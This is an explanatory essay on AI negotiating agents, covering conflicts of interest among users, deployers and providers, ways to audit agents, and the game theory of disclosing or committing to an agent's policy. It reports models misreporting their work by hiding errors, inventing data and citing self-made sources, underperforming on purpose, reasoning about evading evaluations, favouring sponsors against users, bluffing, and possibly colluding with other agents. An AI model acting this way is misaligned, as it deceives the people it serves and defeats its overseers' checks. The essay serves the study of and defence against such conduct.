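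An agent's summary of its own work may also cover up a mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes incidents that OpenAI disclosed from its tests. Some models added instructions to their task summaries that concealed errors, and some invented missing historical data without saying so. In another case, a model asked to find facts about lakes online produced the answer with its own code, uploaded the answer in a file, and cited that file as the source. If an agent reports that a rival quoted $78, the buyer should want to see the rival's message.

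### When the provider or deployer earns from someone else

Suppose the buyer's deployer takes a 2% commission from suppliers. It earns $1.76 on a deal at $88 and $1.60 on a deal at $80, so it earns slightly more when the buyer pays more. The larger problem is that it earns nothing if the agent walks away or buys from a supplier that pays no commission. A fee of 10% of whatever the agent saves below $95 would instead reward lower prices, paying the deployer 70 cents at $88 and $1.50 at $80. The buyer cannot judge the agent's incentives without knowing who pays the deployer and on what basis.

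Providers have begun to earn money from sellers too. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025, merchants paid it a fee on completed purchases. OpenAI said the fee did not affect product results. It also said that when it ranked merchants selling the same product, it considered, among other factors, whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. OpenAI has since repeated a general commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Outsiders cannot directly check how the company trains its models to keep that commitment.

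Advertising could strengthen the incentive. Stocker and Lehr point out that when agents browse in place of people, advertisers lose the human attention they used to pay for and may spend their budgets on developing the agents instead. They also expect less technically skilled users to be the most exposed, since those users use the agent as supplied.

Experiments show that models will follow a deployer's commercial instructions against the user's interest. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested models in situations where a sponsored product benefited the company running the chatbot but left the user worse off. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored option that cost almost twice as much. GPT-5.1 suggested sponsored alternatives in 94% of cases where the user was buying something they had already chosen. In 24% of cases, Qwen 3 Next left out prices that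 made the sponsor look bad. Behaviour also varied with how much the model reasoned and how wealthy the user seemed.

In an earlier experiment, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), shopping agents chose from a mock online store in which the researchers could change prices, positions and labels. By contrast, a "sponsored" tag on a product made these agents less likely to buy it. The two results are compatible, because a model can discount a seller's advertisement and still obey its deployer's preference when only the deployer's instruction has authority.

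Both studies concern shopping recommendations, where the price is fixed. A negotiating agent could also favour a sponsor by contacting it first, bargaining less hard with it, or telling it the buyer's deadline. How often commercial agents do any of this is unknown.

A provider that serves both the buyer's agent and the supplier's has a different conflict of interest, even if it never reads the $95 and the $70 in its logs. If it charges both sides by usage, it earns more from long negotiations than from short ones, and if it takes a fee on completed deals, it gains from any agreement. Agency law would require a human agent in this position to get both sides' consent. The provider may not know that its two customers are negotiating with each other. In that case, deliberate favouritism is unlikely, but nobody has asked either customer for consent.

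### What the buyer can check or change

The buyer's cheapest remedy is its contract with the deployer. The buyer can ask for a list of everyone who pays the deployer in connection with its purchases, a promise that no prompt or supplier list favours those payers, and notice before the model changes. It can also ask for the right to see the system prompt, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. These terms won't reveal concealment by themselves, but a deployer with something to hide would have to disclose it or lie in writing, and the buyer would have a claim if the lie came out later.

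Contracts are less useful against the provider, because most buyers have no contract with it and small deployers accept its standard terms. A buyer concerned about the provider can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download. OpenAI released two in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to run models on their own infrastructure. A buyer that runs its own model writes the whole system prompt, keeps the logs and can read the raw trace. It no longer depends on a provider to keep its $95 separate from the supplier's $70.

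Open weights do not reveal what the model learned in training. A principal cannot read through billions of parameters and find a line such as "prefer this supplier". DeepSeek R1, whose traces left out the hint more often than not, is itself an open-weight model. Using a weaker model to avoid a dishonest deployer may also cost the principal more than the dishonesty would. In Anthropic's office marketplace, buyers with the smaller model tended to pay more. The costs are worth comparing for a company that buys thousands of parts, but it makes little sense for a consumer to run a model at home to avoid a possible commission.

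Behavioural tests come closest to checking the agent's loyalty. The buyer invents two suppliers with identical parts, prices and delivery dates, gives one the name of a firm that may be paying the deployer, and sees which one the agent chooses. The buyer then repeats the test with the names swapped to rule out an effect from the order of the offers. An agent with no preference would pick the suspected sponsor 30 or more times in 40 trials only about once in a thousand such series. In a second version, the suspected sponsor asks $88 and the other supplier $80, to test whether the agent will spend an extra $8 of the buyer's money to favour the sponsor.

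Such a test works even if the bias is outside the model. The deployer's software might remove cheap suppliers from the list before the model sees it. The prompt and the trace would then show nothing wrong, but the planted $80 supplier would never receive an enquiry. But a test finds only the biases that someone thought to look for, and it assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing. OpenAI's tests of Astra found examples of strategic underperformance and of reasoning about how to get round an evaluation. A deployer could also recognise a test account. The buyer should therefore mix its planted cases with real orders, through the same account and in the same format.

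All these tests lose their value if the model changes afterwards, and a model can change while keeping its name. According to its release notes, OpenAI lowered the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT on 10 January 2026 because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake and restored it on 4 February. From March, paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking were moved to GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model not listed in the selection menu. OpenAI disclosed these changes, but a principal whose agent bargained badly in late January would have had to read the notes to suspect the reduced thinking time. A deployer that moves its customers to a cheaper model may not disclose the change at all.

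*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether a service's answers match those of a trusted copy of the model. The tester sends the same prompts to both many times, measures how different the two sets of answers are, and works out how large a difference chance alone would produce. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the best version of the test caught typical alterations about 77% of the time. When the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Such a difference may come from a compressed copy or altered settings, so it does not prove that anyone swapped the model to save money.

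For a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6, the buyer has no trusted copy of the model. It can only save the service's answers to fixed prompts on the day it signs, then repeat the prompts each month and compare the answers. This would show that something had changed, but not what. Cai, Shi and colleagues also found, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), that tests based on text alone do badly when a provider serves a lightly compressed model or uses a cheaper model for only some of its answers.

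The machine-part buyer would have trouble running even the monthly test, because it deals with a purchasing agent and can't query the underlying model directly. The deployer would have to give it an account for direct queries, and could connect that account to the right model while running the negotiations on another. Attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware about which program is running, could let the buyer detect this switch if it covered the negotiations themselves.

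## What does a party lose when the other side can read its agent's policy?

The supplier would also like to test the buyer's agent, because an agent it can predict is easier to bargain against. A simplified version of the machine-part deal shows how much that predictability would cost the buyer.

### One final offer

Suppose the supplier names a single price, and the buyer's agent can only accept or refuse. The supplier's cost is $70, and it thinks the agent's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $70 and $100. The agent accepts a price p if its limit is at least p, which has probability (100 − p)/30. The supplier earns p − 70 on each sale, so its expected gain is (p − 70)(100 − p)/30. This is zero at $70, where it makes no profit, and at $100, where it makes no sales, and highest halfway between, at $85. At that price, the supplier sells half the time and earns $15 per sale, for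 an expected gain of $7.50.

Buyers who accept $85 have limits between $85 and $100, so they gain $7.50 on average. Since a sale happens half the time, the buyer's expected gain is $3.75. When the limit is below $85, the deal fails even though the part is worth more to the buyer than it costs to make. Each failed deal forgoes an average gain of $7.50, and deals fail half the time, so the expected loss from failed deals is also $3.75.

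If the supplier can read the limit first, it charges exactly that (or a cent less, to give the agent a reason to accept).

| | Limit hidden, price $85 | Limit readable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 50% | 100% |
| Supplier's expected gain | $7.50 | $15.00 |
| Buyer's expected gain | $3.75 | $0 |
| Possible gain lost | $3.75 | $0 |

When the supplier can read the buyer's limit, bargaining is more efficient because no worthwhile deal fails, but the supplier takes the whole gain. A buyer with a limit of $80 now gets the part, but pays $80 and is no better off than without it. A buyer with a limit of $95 pays $95 instead of $85 and loses $10. The number of completed deals rises, but it doesn't measure this loss.

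These figures depend on the supplier making the last offer. If the buyer's agent made a single final offer of $75, a supplier that had read the $95 would still have to accept $75 or make no sale.

Language models show the same dependence. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models bargain over a single good. When the seller made the only offer, showing it the buyer's exact value raised its average gain for all ten models. When the buyer made the only offer, the seller's gain stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten. The comparison is imperfect because in the baseline both sides also knew whether a profitable price existed.

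In longer talks, each agent saw both figures. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached agreement in 93% of negotiations, up from 70%, but the deals became much more lopsided. On a scale where an even split scores 1 and a 94-to-6 split scores about 0.23, the average fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, however, agents had more time to reply and could resist some of the pressure, and seven of the ten models did better with full information on a measure that combines agreement and balance.

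Disclosure can also reduce efficiency. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, full disclosure to everyone lowered the total gain for nine of the ten models. Sellers asked for more, and buyers offered less with most models, so worthwhile trades failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the total fell from 95% to 64% of the maximum.

An agent may also fail to use what it knows. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3 agents bargained over a car with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. Informed agents correctly identified the other side's priorities in their reasoning, then made concessions without getting enough in return. This result should not much reassure the $95 buyer, because a supplier that knows the limit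 only has to ask for $95, which takes much less skill than trading ten terms against each other.

### A known concession rule

A supplier that can read how the agent makes concessions can push it to its limit, even if the limit itself is hidden. Suppose the agent opens at $75 and adds $5 after each refusal, up to $95. A supplier that reads this rule refuses four times and accepts the fifth offer, at $95. Moving the $95 into a separate program that blocks higher offers doesn't help, since the supplier can keep refusing until the offers stop rising. It might settle earlier only if delay would hurt it.

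A more careful agent might concede only when the supplier does, dollar for dollar. A supplier that reads this rule opens at $115. After each side has moved $20, they meet at $95.

Randomising fully protects the agent when the other side gains only by predicting its next move. If the agent picks at random which of two suppliers to call first, knowing that the odds are even doesn't help either supplier. But random concessions don't protect a limit. If the agent raises its offer by a random $2 to $8 each time and still stops at $95, a supplier that has read the policy can't predict the next offer, but it knows the limit and can hold out for $95.

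A random risk of losing the deal works better. Suppose the agent walks away with probability one third if the supplier refuses $85, and with probability one half if it refuses $90. At $90, the supplier can take a gain of $20 or refuse for an even chance of gaining $25, which is worth $12.50, so it takes the $20. At $85, it can take a gain of $15 or refuse for a two-thirds chance of gaining $20, which is worth $13.33, so it accepts $85 and the buyer saves $10.

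The agent must walk away, though, even when a deal at $90 would have left the buyer $5 better off. The rule also works only if the supplier knows about it, so here the buyer would want the supplier to read the agent's policy. Otherwise, the supplier might refuse $85 out of habit and lose the sale, and the buyer would go without the part and gain nothing.

### What the offers reveal by themselves

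A supplier that can't read the agent's instructions can still learn from its offers. If the agent is obeying its mandate, an offer of $80 shows that its limit is at least $80. If every buyer with a limit above $80 would have made the same offer, the supplier now thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $80 and $100. A final price of $85 would then succeed three times in four, for an average profit of $11.25, compared with $10 from accepting the $80.

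The pattern of offers can reveal much more. Suppose the agent offers $75, then $85, then $90. Its steps are halving, and if they continue to halve, the remaining steps of $2.50, $1.25 and so on add up to $5. The offers are heading for $95. In general, if each step is a fraction r of the one before, the offers approach

last offer + last step × r/(1 − r).

With r = 1/2, that gives $90 + $5 × 1 = $95. Three offers are enough to calculate the agent's limit if the supplier correctly guesses that the agent closes a constant share of the remaining gap each time. If the agent instead raises its offer by $5 each time, the offers alone reveal less, because $75, $80 and $85 don't show where the increases will stop.

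Noise delays this inference but does not prevent it. Suppose the agent opens $20 below its limit, give or take a random error of about $4. A counterparty who knows this rule can estimate the limit to within about $4 from one opening. If the limit stays the same, averaging sixteen openings narrows the estimate to within about $1, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.

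The best protection is to make offers that don't depend on the limit. An agent that bases its offers on market prices sends the same messages whether its limit is $90 or $100, at least until the price reaches $90. The supplier then learns only that the limit is at least the latest offer.

Estimating the other side's position has become a standard task for negotiating models. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of bargaining agents, has each agent estimate the other side's reservation value and how likely that side is to be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* quantifies the loss from what an agent discloses.

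### Exploiting an agent that learns

Economists and computer scientists have studied whether an agent that learns from past deals is harder to exploit than one that follows a fixed rule. They use a standard type of learner, which chooses among the same options over many rounds and keeps track of the rewards from each. Its regret is the total reward it would have received from always choosing the best single option in hindsight, minus the total it did receive. A learner is called no-regret if its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its expected regret per round approaches zero.

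Many common no-regret algorithms are also mean-based, meaning they almost always choose the option with the highest total reward so far. Formally, over T rounds, if one option's total reward so far trails another's by more than γT, the learner picks the trailing option with probability at most γ, where γ approaches zero as T grows.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer that uses a no-regret learning algorithm. The buyer's value for the item is drawn anew each round from a distribution that both sides know, so the seller has no fixed limit to discover and can profit only from the way the buyer learns.

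In their main example, scaled to dollars and 1,200 orders, the item is worth $25 to the buyer half the time, $50 a quarter of the time and $100 a quarter of the time. The best fixed price, found by the same reasoning as the $85 offer, earns the seller $30,000. The seller earns $40,000 by instead giving the item away for the first 600 orders and then charging $100. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value. When the item is worth $50, buying has built up such a good record that the buyer keeps paying $100 until the end, which wipes out its earlier gains. When the item is worth $25, the buyer stops buying at about order 800.

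With more elaborate schemes of this kind, the seller can earn arbitrarily close to the item's full value to the buyer, here $60,000. Braverman and colleagues prove this for every mean-based buyer over enough rounds, and the same scheme works whatever the distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers and shows that the seller doesn't need to know their exact algorithm.

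The result assumes that the buyer is willing to bid more than the item is worth to it. A firm limit in the mandate prevents this, but the seller can still exploit the buyer to some extent. In a second version of the example, the buyer never bids above the item's value. The seller accepts only $50 for the first 400 orders, then accepts $25 as well. When the item is worth $100, the buyer keeps bidding $50 because that bid has the better record, although the seller would now accept $25. The seller earns $35,000.

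Braverman and colleagues also describe a no-regret buyer from which the seller can earn no more than it would with the fixed price, apart from an amount that becomes negligible over many rounds. This buyer also compares its results with those it would have got by playing as if its value were lower. In the first version of the example, a buyer with a value of $50 would notice that it does better by stopping when it would stop with a value of $25.

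*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies the same question for games in general. A player's Stackelberg value is what it would earn by publicly committing to its best strategy and letting the other side respond as well as it can. Against any no-regret learner, a player can earn nearly this much per round, provided the learner has no option that another option always matches or beats.

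Against a mean-based learner, the player can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value. In one example game, the learner has three options and the Stackelberg value is zero. The player spends the first half of the game making one option look bad. In the second half that option becomes the learner's best, but its poor record keeps the learner away from it, and the player averages about 1 per round over the whole game. The player doesn't need the learner's code, because the past payoffs of each option are nearly enough to predict the learner's next choice.

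Deng and colleagues prove that this extra gain is impossible if the learner has only two options, if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same total, or if the learner has no swap regret. A learner has no swap regret if it could not have done much better by switching from one option to another every time it chose the first. The negotiation over the machine part would meet the second condition if the two sides were certain to reach a deal and split the $25 surplus, but it does not because the talks can fail.

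The protection that comes from eliminating swap regret is also harder to get in bargaining than in simple games. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that this protection can take effect very slowly, and that games with private information or several moves require stronger conditions. Price negotiations usually have both features. According to *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026), eliminating full swap regret is computationally intractable in the online setting, but efficient methods exist for a variant called profile swap regret.

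### What carries over to a language-model agent

Many language-model agents start each negotiation with no memory of earlier ones. The supplier then can't manipulate what the agent learns from one negotiation to the next, but it faces the same policy every time and can look for the best response to it.

An agent that keeps a history of past deals fits the theory better. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that language models' regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in many, but not all, of the repeated decisions tested. When regret grows this slowly, Deng and colleagues' guarantee for the exploiting player should apply. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) extends their benchmark to learners with private information, such as a hidden price limit. However, *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that a player facing two learners at once may earn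 less than the Stackelberg value.

The larger losses require a mean-based agent, and low regret does not prove that a language model is mean-based. Some developers may build a mean-based agent on purpose. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, modelled a negotiating agent on a method equivalent to Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, which Braverman and colleagues list as mean-based. The agent only approximates the method, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the record of its past negotiations, its results mostly did not improve over 20 rounds.

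The theorems also concern very long series of deals with the same counterparty, so the dollar figures are not forecasts for a buyer who orders a dozen parts a year. The pattern is still a realistic danger, because an agent that chooses suppliers by their average past savings could keep ordering from one that started with low prices and then raised them. The agent can avoid most of that risk by comparing each new price with current alternatives.

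### Which disclosure does the most harm?

A party usually loses least when the other side learns only the name of its agent's model, more when the other side sees the system prompt, still more when it sees the live reasoning trace, and most when it has a runnable copy of the agent.

How much the buyer loses when the supplier reads its agent's system prompt depends on what the prompt contains. If the prompt states the $95 limit and the supplier makes the final offer, the buyer loses everything it could lose on this deal. A prompt without the limit reveals only tactics, but if those include a concession rule, revealing it can cost the buyer just as much.

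A live trace can also reveal the limit, along with how the agent is reacting to the latest offer. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a seller whose cost was $22.40 told the buyer that $25 was below its cost. In its private reasoning, the seller had noted that $25 would earn it $2.60 and decided to push for more. The buyer believed the claim and inferred that the cost was probably above $25. It raised its offer to $26, which the seller also refused, and the talks failed. If the buyer had read the seller's reasoning, it could have held firm at $25. The bluff would have failed, but the seller might have made a sale.

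A trace shows only the current negotiation, while a runnable copy lets the supplier try out others. In a real negotiation, the supplier gets one attempt at each message, and a bad one may end the talks. With a copy, it can return to the same point and try a different price, excuse or deadline as often as it likes, without the buyer seeing. If the copy includes the mandate and answers consistently, the supplier can find the highest whole-dollar price between $70 and $100 that the agent will accept in five trials, since each trial halves the range. If the answers vary, the supplier can repeat each trial to estimate the odds of acceptance.

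Even if the mandate is removed from the copy, the supplier can still estimate the buyer's limit. It can run the copy with limits of $75, $80 and so on up to $100, record the offers the copy makes at each limit, and see which set best matches the real agent's offers.

If the buyer names the public model behind its agent, the supplier can rent that model, write a plausible purchasing prompt and practise negotiating against it. The supplier will not have the deployer's prompt and software, the agent's mandate or its memory of any past deals, so the imitation may behave quite differently from the real agent.

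Liu and colleagues show that even an imperfect imitation of an opponent can be useful. Their agent generates five possible moves, simulates each one against a model that imitates the opponent's past behaviour, and makes the move with the best simulated result. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, this method improved results more than the alternatives in 11 of 12 combinations of model and role, though some margins were small. The imitation became more accurate as the history grew, so a supplier with a long record of past talks can build a partial copy of the other side's agent without being given one.

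The paper also proves that the loss from rehearsing against an imperfect copy grows at most in proportion to the sum of the copy's errors over the opponent's turns. This reassures the supplier only if the errors are small in every situation that might come up, including those it has never seen. A hidden instruction to walk away at a certain point could make the copy badly wrong at that point.

Keeping the model's name secret therefore does little to protect the buyer, especially when most agents run on one of three companies' models and a supplier can rehearse against all three. The buyer has more to gain from protecting the mandate, the prompt and the records of past negotiations.

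## When does a party gain by showing its agent's policy to the other side?

A party gains by showing its agent's policy when the policy rules out a concession that the counterparty would otherwise wait for. Suppose the machine-part buyer tells its agent to refuse any price above $75 and makes sure that nobody can change this instruction before the talks end. If the supplier can see that the limit is fixed, its best reply is to sell at $75, because it gains $5 from the sale and nothing without one. The buyer gains $20, and the $95 it would have been willing to pay no longer affects the price.

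### Binding the agent in public

Schelling (1956) described this tactic in *An Essay on Bargaining*, long before anyone could use software for it. His buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. The seller may not believe a claim that $16,000 is the limit, so the buyer makes the claim true by betting a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. He could also send an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 "but not a cent more" and cannot meet again for months.

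Both devices work only if the seller knows about them. If the seller can't see the commitment, the buyer loses flexibility and gains nothing. The seller must also be unable to undo it, and Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. With an AI agent, the supplier might phone the purchasing manager and offer the part at $88. If the manager can edit the mandate, the supplier has little reason to take the $75 limit seriously. The buyer therefore has to show that nobody can raise the limit in time. This conflicts with good supervision, because an agent that asks a person about hard cases is a poor commitment device, though it may serve its principal well.

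The buyer also takes a risk, because it may not know the supplier's cost. If the part cost $78 to make, the $75 limit would prevent a deal worth $17 to the two sides together.

The supplier can use the same tactic and bind its own agent to refuse anything below $90. Suppose two flexible agents would agree on the midpoint, $82.50.

| | Supplier stays flexible | Supplier binds at $90 |
|---|---|---|
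| Buyer stays flexible | $12.50 each | Buyer $5, supplier $20 |
| Buyer binds at $75 | Buyer $20, supplier $5 | No deal, $0 each |

A side that sees the other's commitment before making its own will give way, since $5 is better than nothing. But if both commit before either has seen the other's move, as in Schelling's example of two bargainers whose binding letters cross in the post, they lose the $25 surplus. If each side chooses at random whether to bind itself, neither gains by changing its odds when both bind 60% of the time. The deal then fails in 36% of cases, and each side expects $8, less than the $12.50 it would get if neither could bind.

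Commitments may do less damage when a party can break them by accepting a loss. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta models bargainers who lose something by conceding, and concludes that those familiar with each other agree immediately. Otherwise, agreement can take time while the demands change gradually.

### Public and secret instructions

Open contracts with agents can also lead both sides to the same deal. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies principals who send agents to play a game under contracts that everyone knows. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The paper shows that every such outcome can become the only equilibrium of the game with agents, even after excluding equilibria that rest on empty threats.

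For the machine part, the buyer might pay its deployer a fee only if the price is $82.50 or less, and the supplier might pay its deployer only if the price is $82.50 or more. Then $82.50 is the only price at which both deployers earn a fee, and each can see that the other has no reason to hold out for a better price. Contracts built around $78 or $90 would work just as well, so openness doesn't determine who gets the better deal.

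Disclosure can also harm people outside the game. Fershtman and colleagues discuss Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. The best outcome for the firms together usually means high prices for their customers, so a buyer might pay more if two suppliers showed each other their agents' contracts.

A party loses these benefits if it can secretly change the policy after showing it. Suppose the buyer shows the $75 mandate but can later alter it without the supplier noticing. If the supplier then asks for $88, the buyer would rather raise the limit and gain $7 than lose the deal. The supplier can work this out in advance, so it ignores the $75 limit.

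Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that a contract that the other side never sees cannot commit the agent if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and if both have the same preferences over income and effort. His argument uses Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own.

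These conditions typically fail, though, and Katz shows that when they do, a contract written only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent. Suppose deployers in this trade usually earn a share of any saving below last year's price, here $85. A deployer paid this way earns nothing at $88 and has little reason to build an agent that settles there. A supplier that knows how deployers are usually paid can expect the agent to resist prices above $85, even without seeing the contract.

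*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates the advantage of moving first. The argument assumes that the supplier is already sure which instructions the buyer will choose. The supplier therefore dismisses any contrary report as an error, and the buyer cannot influence it by choosing differently. A supplier that is unsure would pay attention to a fairly reliable report, so imperfect evidence can still be useful.

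### Programs that read each other

A commitment to a fixed limit of $75 stays the same whatever the supplier has done, whereas a program can make its choice depend on the other side's program. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces this idea to a 1988 article by Howard and credits Tennenholtz with developing it formally.

Suppose the buyer and the supplier also have to agree on a delivery schedule. Each agent can state its real constraints or exaggerate them to get a more convenient date, and both choose at the same time. The payoffs below form a prisoner's dilemma.

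| | Supplier is honest | Supplier exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer is honest | $3 each | Buyer $0, supplier $5 |
| Buyer exaggerates | Buyer $5, supplier $0 | $1 each |

The buyer gains more by exaggerating, whether the supplier is honest ($5 instead of $3) or also exaggerates ($1 instead of $0). The same is true for the supplier, so both exaggerate and get $1 each, although both would prefer the $3 each would get if both were honest.

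*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets each player submit a program that can read the other's text. In this example, the program would be "if the other program is identical to this one, be honest; otherwise, exaggerate". If both sides submit it, each gets $3. If the buyer submits anything else, the supplier's program exaggerates, and the buyer gets at most $1. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so honesty is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always exaggerate are also an equilibrium, so letting the programs read each other makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it.

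Tennenholtz proves a general version of this result. Any feasible division of the gains can be a program equilibrium if each player gets at least its threat point, the most it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the machine-part deal, each side can secure $0 by walking away, so every price from $70 to $95 qualifies. The two sides still have to agree on one price. If the buyer's program trades only with an exact copy of itself at $75, and the supplier's only with an exact copy of itself at $90, the deal fails because the programs differ.

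Exact matching is also fragile. Two programs that behave identically won't cooperate if one contains an extra space. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) replaces the comparison with a simulation. Its program cooperates with a small fixed probability, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Without the small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With a probability of 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. The last level cooperates, and each level above copies that choice. A program that always exaggerates would get $5 in 5% of cases and $1 in the rest, or $1.20 on average, well below $3.

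Another repair is to have a program cooperate only when it can prove that the other will too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses DupocBot, a program from earlier work that defects unless it can find such a proof within a set length. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each needs a proof about a choice that depends on the other's proof. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate, and it meets the condition because a proof of it would cause both to cooperate. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it never cooperates without proof.

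These methods are hard to use on arbitrary programs. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 open tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only partial information about each other. They prove that openness adds no new stable outcomes (in pure strategies) if each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees. In the delivery example, both agents would exaggerate again. A supplier faces the same problem if the buyer's agent can tell a test from a real order, or if the deployer can show one system prompt and run another.

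In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. The researchers who ran them treat this as a possible danger, because AI agents assigned to check each other could use the same information to collude. A principal has a similar reason for caution if its agent and the counterparty's agent can agree on something that suits the agents' deployers better than the deployers' customers.

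### Language models as readers

Language models can judge what a program will probably do without a formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models predict a strategy's behavior from its code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. At 88% accuracy, a counterparty relying on o4-mini would have misjudged about one program in eight, although newer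 models may do better.

The researchers then had Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs for two repeated games. Before each new set of rounds, the model could read the opponent's previous program and the record of play. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. All three types scored best against the cooperative agents, which lost some points to the others but not many. The programs read the opponent's code most in the first set of rounds and later relied more on the record of play.

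Glass has players submit their strategies in plain language instead of code. One player, the dictator, can either split a sum equally or keep it all. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides which option the dictator's strategy requires. "Mirror", which shares only with strategies that would share with it, won a tournament of nine strategies judged by Claude Opus 4.6. "Selfish", which always keeps everything, came last, just behind "Generous", which always shares.

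The scoring favours conditional sharing. Each extra dollar counts for less than the one before, so with a sum of 60, receiving a share adds about five times as much to a player's score as giving one takes away. Glass also points out that when two conditional players like Mirror meet, mutual sharing and mutual taking fit their rules equally well, so the judge has to choose. The tournament had one neutral judge, and players were assumed to follow their documents. In a negotiation, the supplier would use its own reader to interpret a text written by the buyer, who could try to mislead that reader and then run a different policy.

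### Showing a limit only to a committed counterpart

Opening the agents' programs doesn't remove the problem of private limits. In 1983, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no set of rules can solve it in general when the parties can state their limits but not prove them. Suppose the supplier's cost and the buyer's limit could each be anywhere between $70 and $100. Then no rules can make every worthwhile deal happen while both sides take part willingly, have reason to be honest, and need no outside money.

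If the buyer paid the supplier's stated cost and the supplier received the buyer's stated limit, neither could gain by lying, because each side's own statement would affect only whether the deal happens. But with a cost of $70 and a limit of $95, the buyer pays $70, the supplier receives $95, and somebody else has to provide the missing $25. If all values are equally likely, the outside payment averages $5 per negotiation, and no other rules achieve the same result for less. Without outside money, the best rules complete only the deals in which the buyer's limit exceeds the supplier's cost by at least $7.50, which captures about 84% of the possible gain.

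DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, change one of these conditions by letting parties prove their private information. Proof alone would not protect a buyer facing a supplier that moves last, so in their model each party waits until its program has checked the other side's program before deciding whether to reveal its information.

For the machine part, both sides could submit a program that first checks whether the other side has submitted the same terms. If it has, the programs reveal the supplier's true cost and the buyer's true limit, and they trade at the price halfway between the two whenever the limit is higher. With a cost of $70 and a limit of $95, the price is $82.50. If the terms differ, the program refuses to trade and reveals nothing, so a buyer can't learn the supplier's cost by submitting a different program.

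DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that these games can reach any outcome in which each party, knowing only its own information, expects to do at least as well as it could if the others were punishing it. These outcomes include every Pareto optimal one. The parties no longer need an incentive to report honestly, because they can't make false reports.

In the earlier example with one final offer, the supplier charged $85. Under the halfway rule, a buyer willing to pay $80 gains $5 instead of nothing, one willing to pay $95 gains $12.50 instead of $10, and one willing to pay $100 gains $15 either way. The buyer's average gain doubles to $7.50. The supplier's expected profit stays at $7.50, because it sells twice as often at half the average profit per sale.

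The theorem requires each side to know that the program it has read is the one that will act. Both sides must also aim for the same outcome and, in the general version, share a trustworthy random signal. Reading a program might also reveal the limit stored in it. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest either keeping the strategy and the private data in separate modules or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed box. The box would erase its contents if a copy tried to take out something the other side's program had refused to disclose. They say that current institutions and AI systems lack the transparency and commitment this requires.

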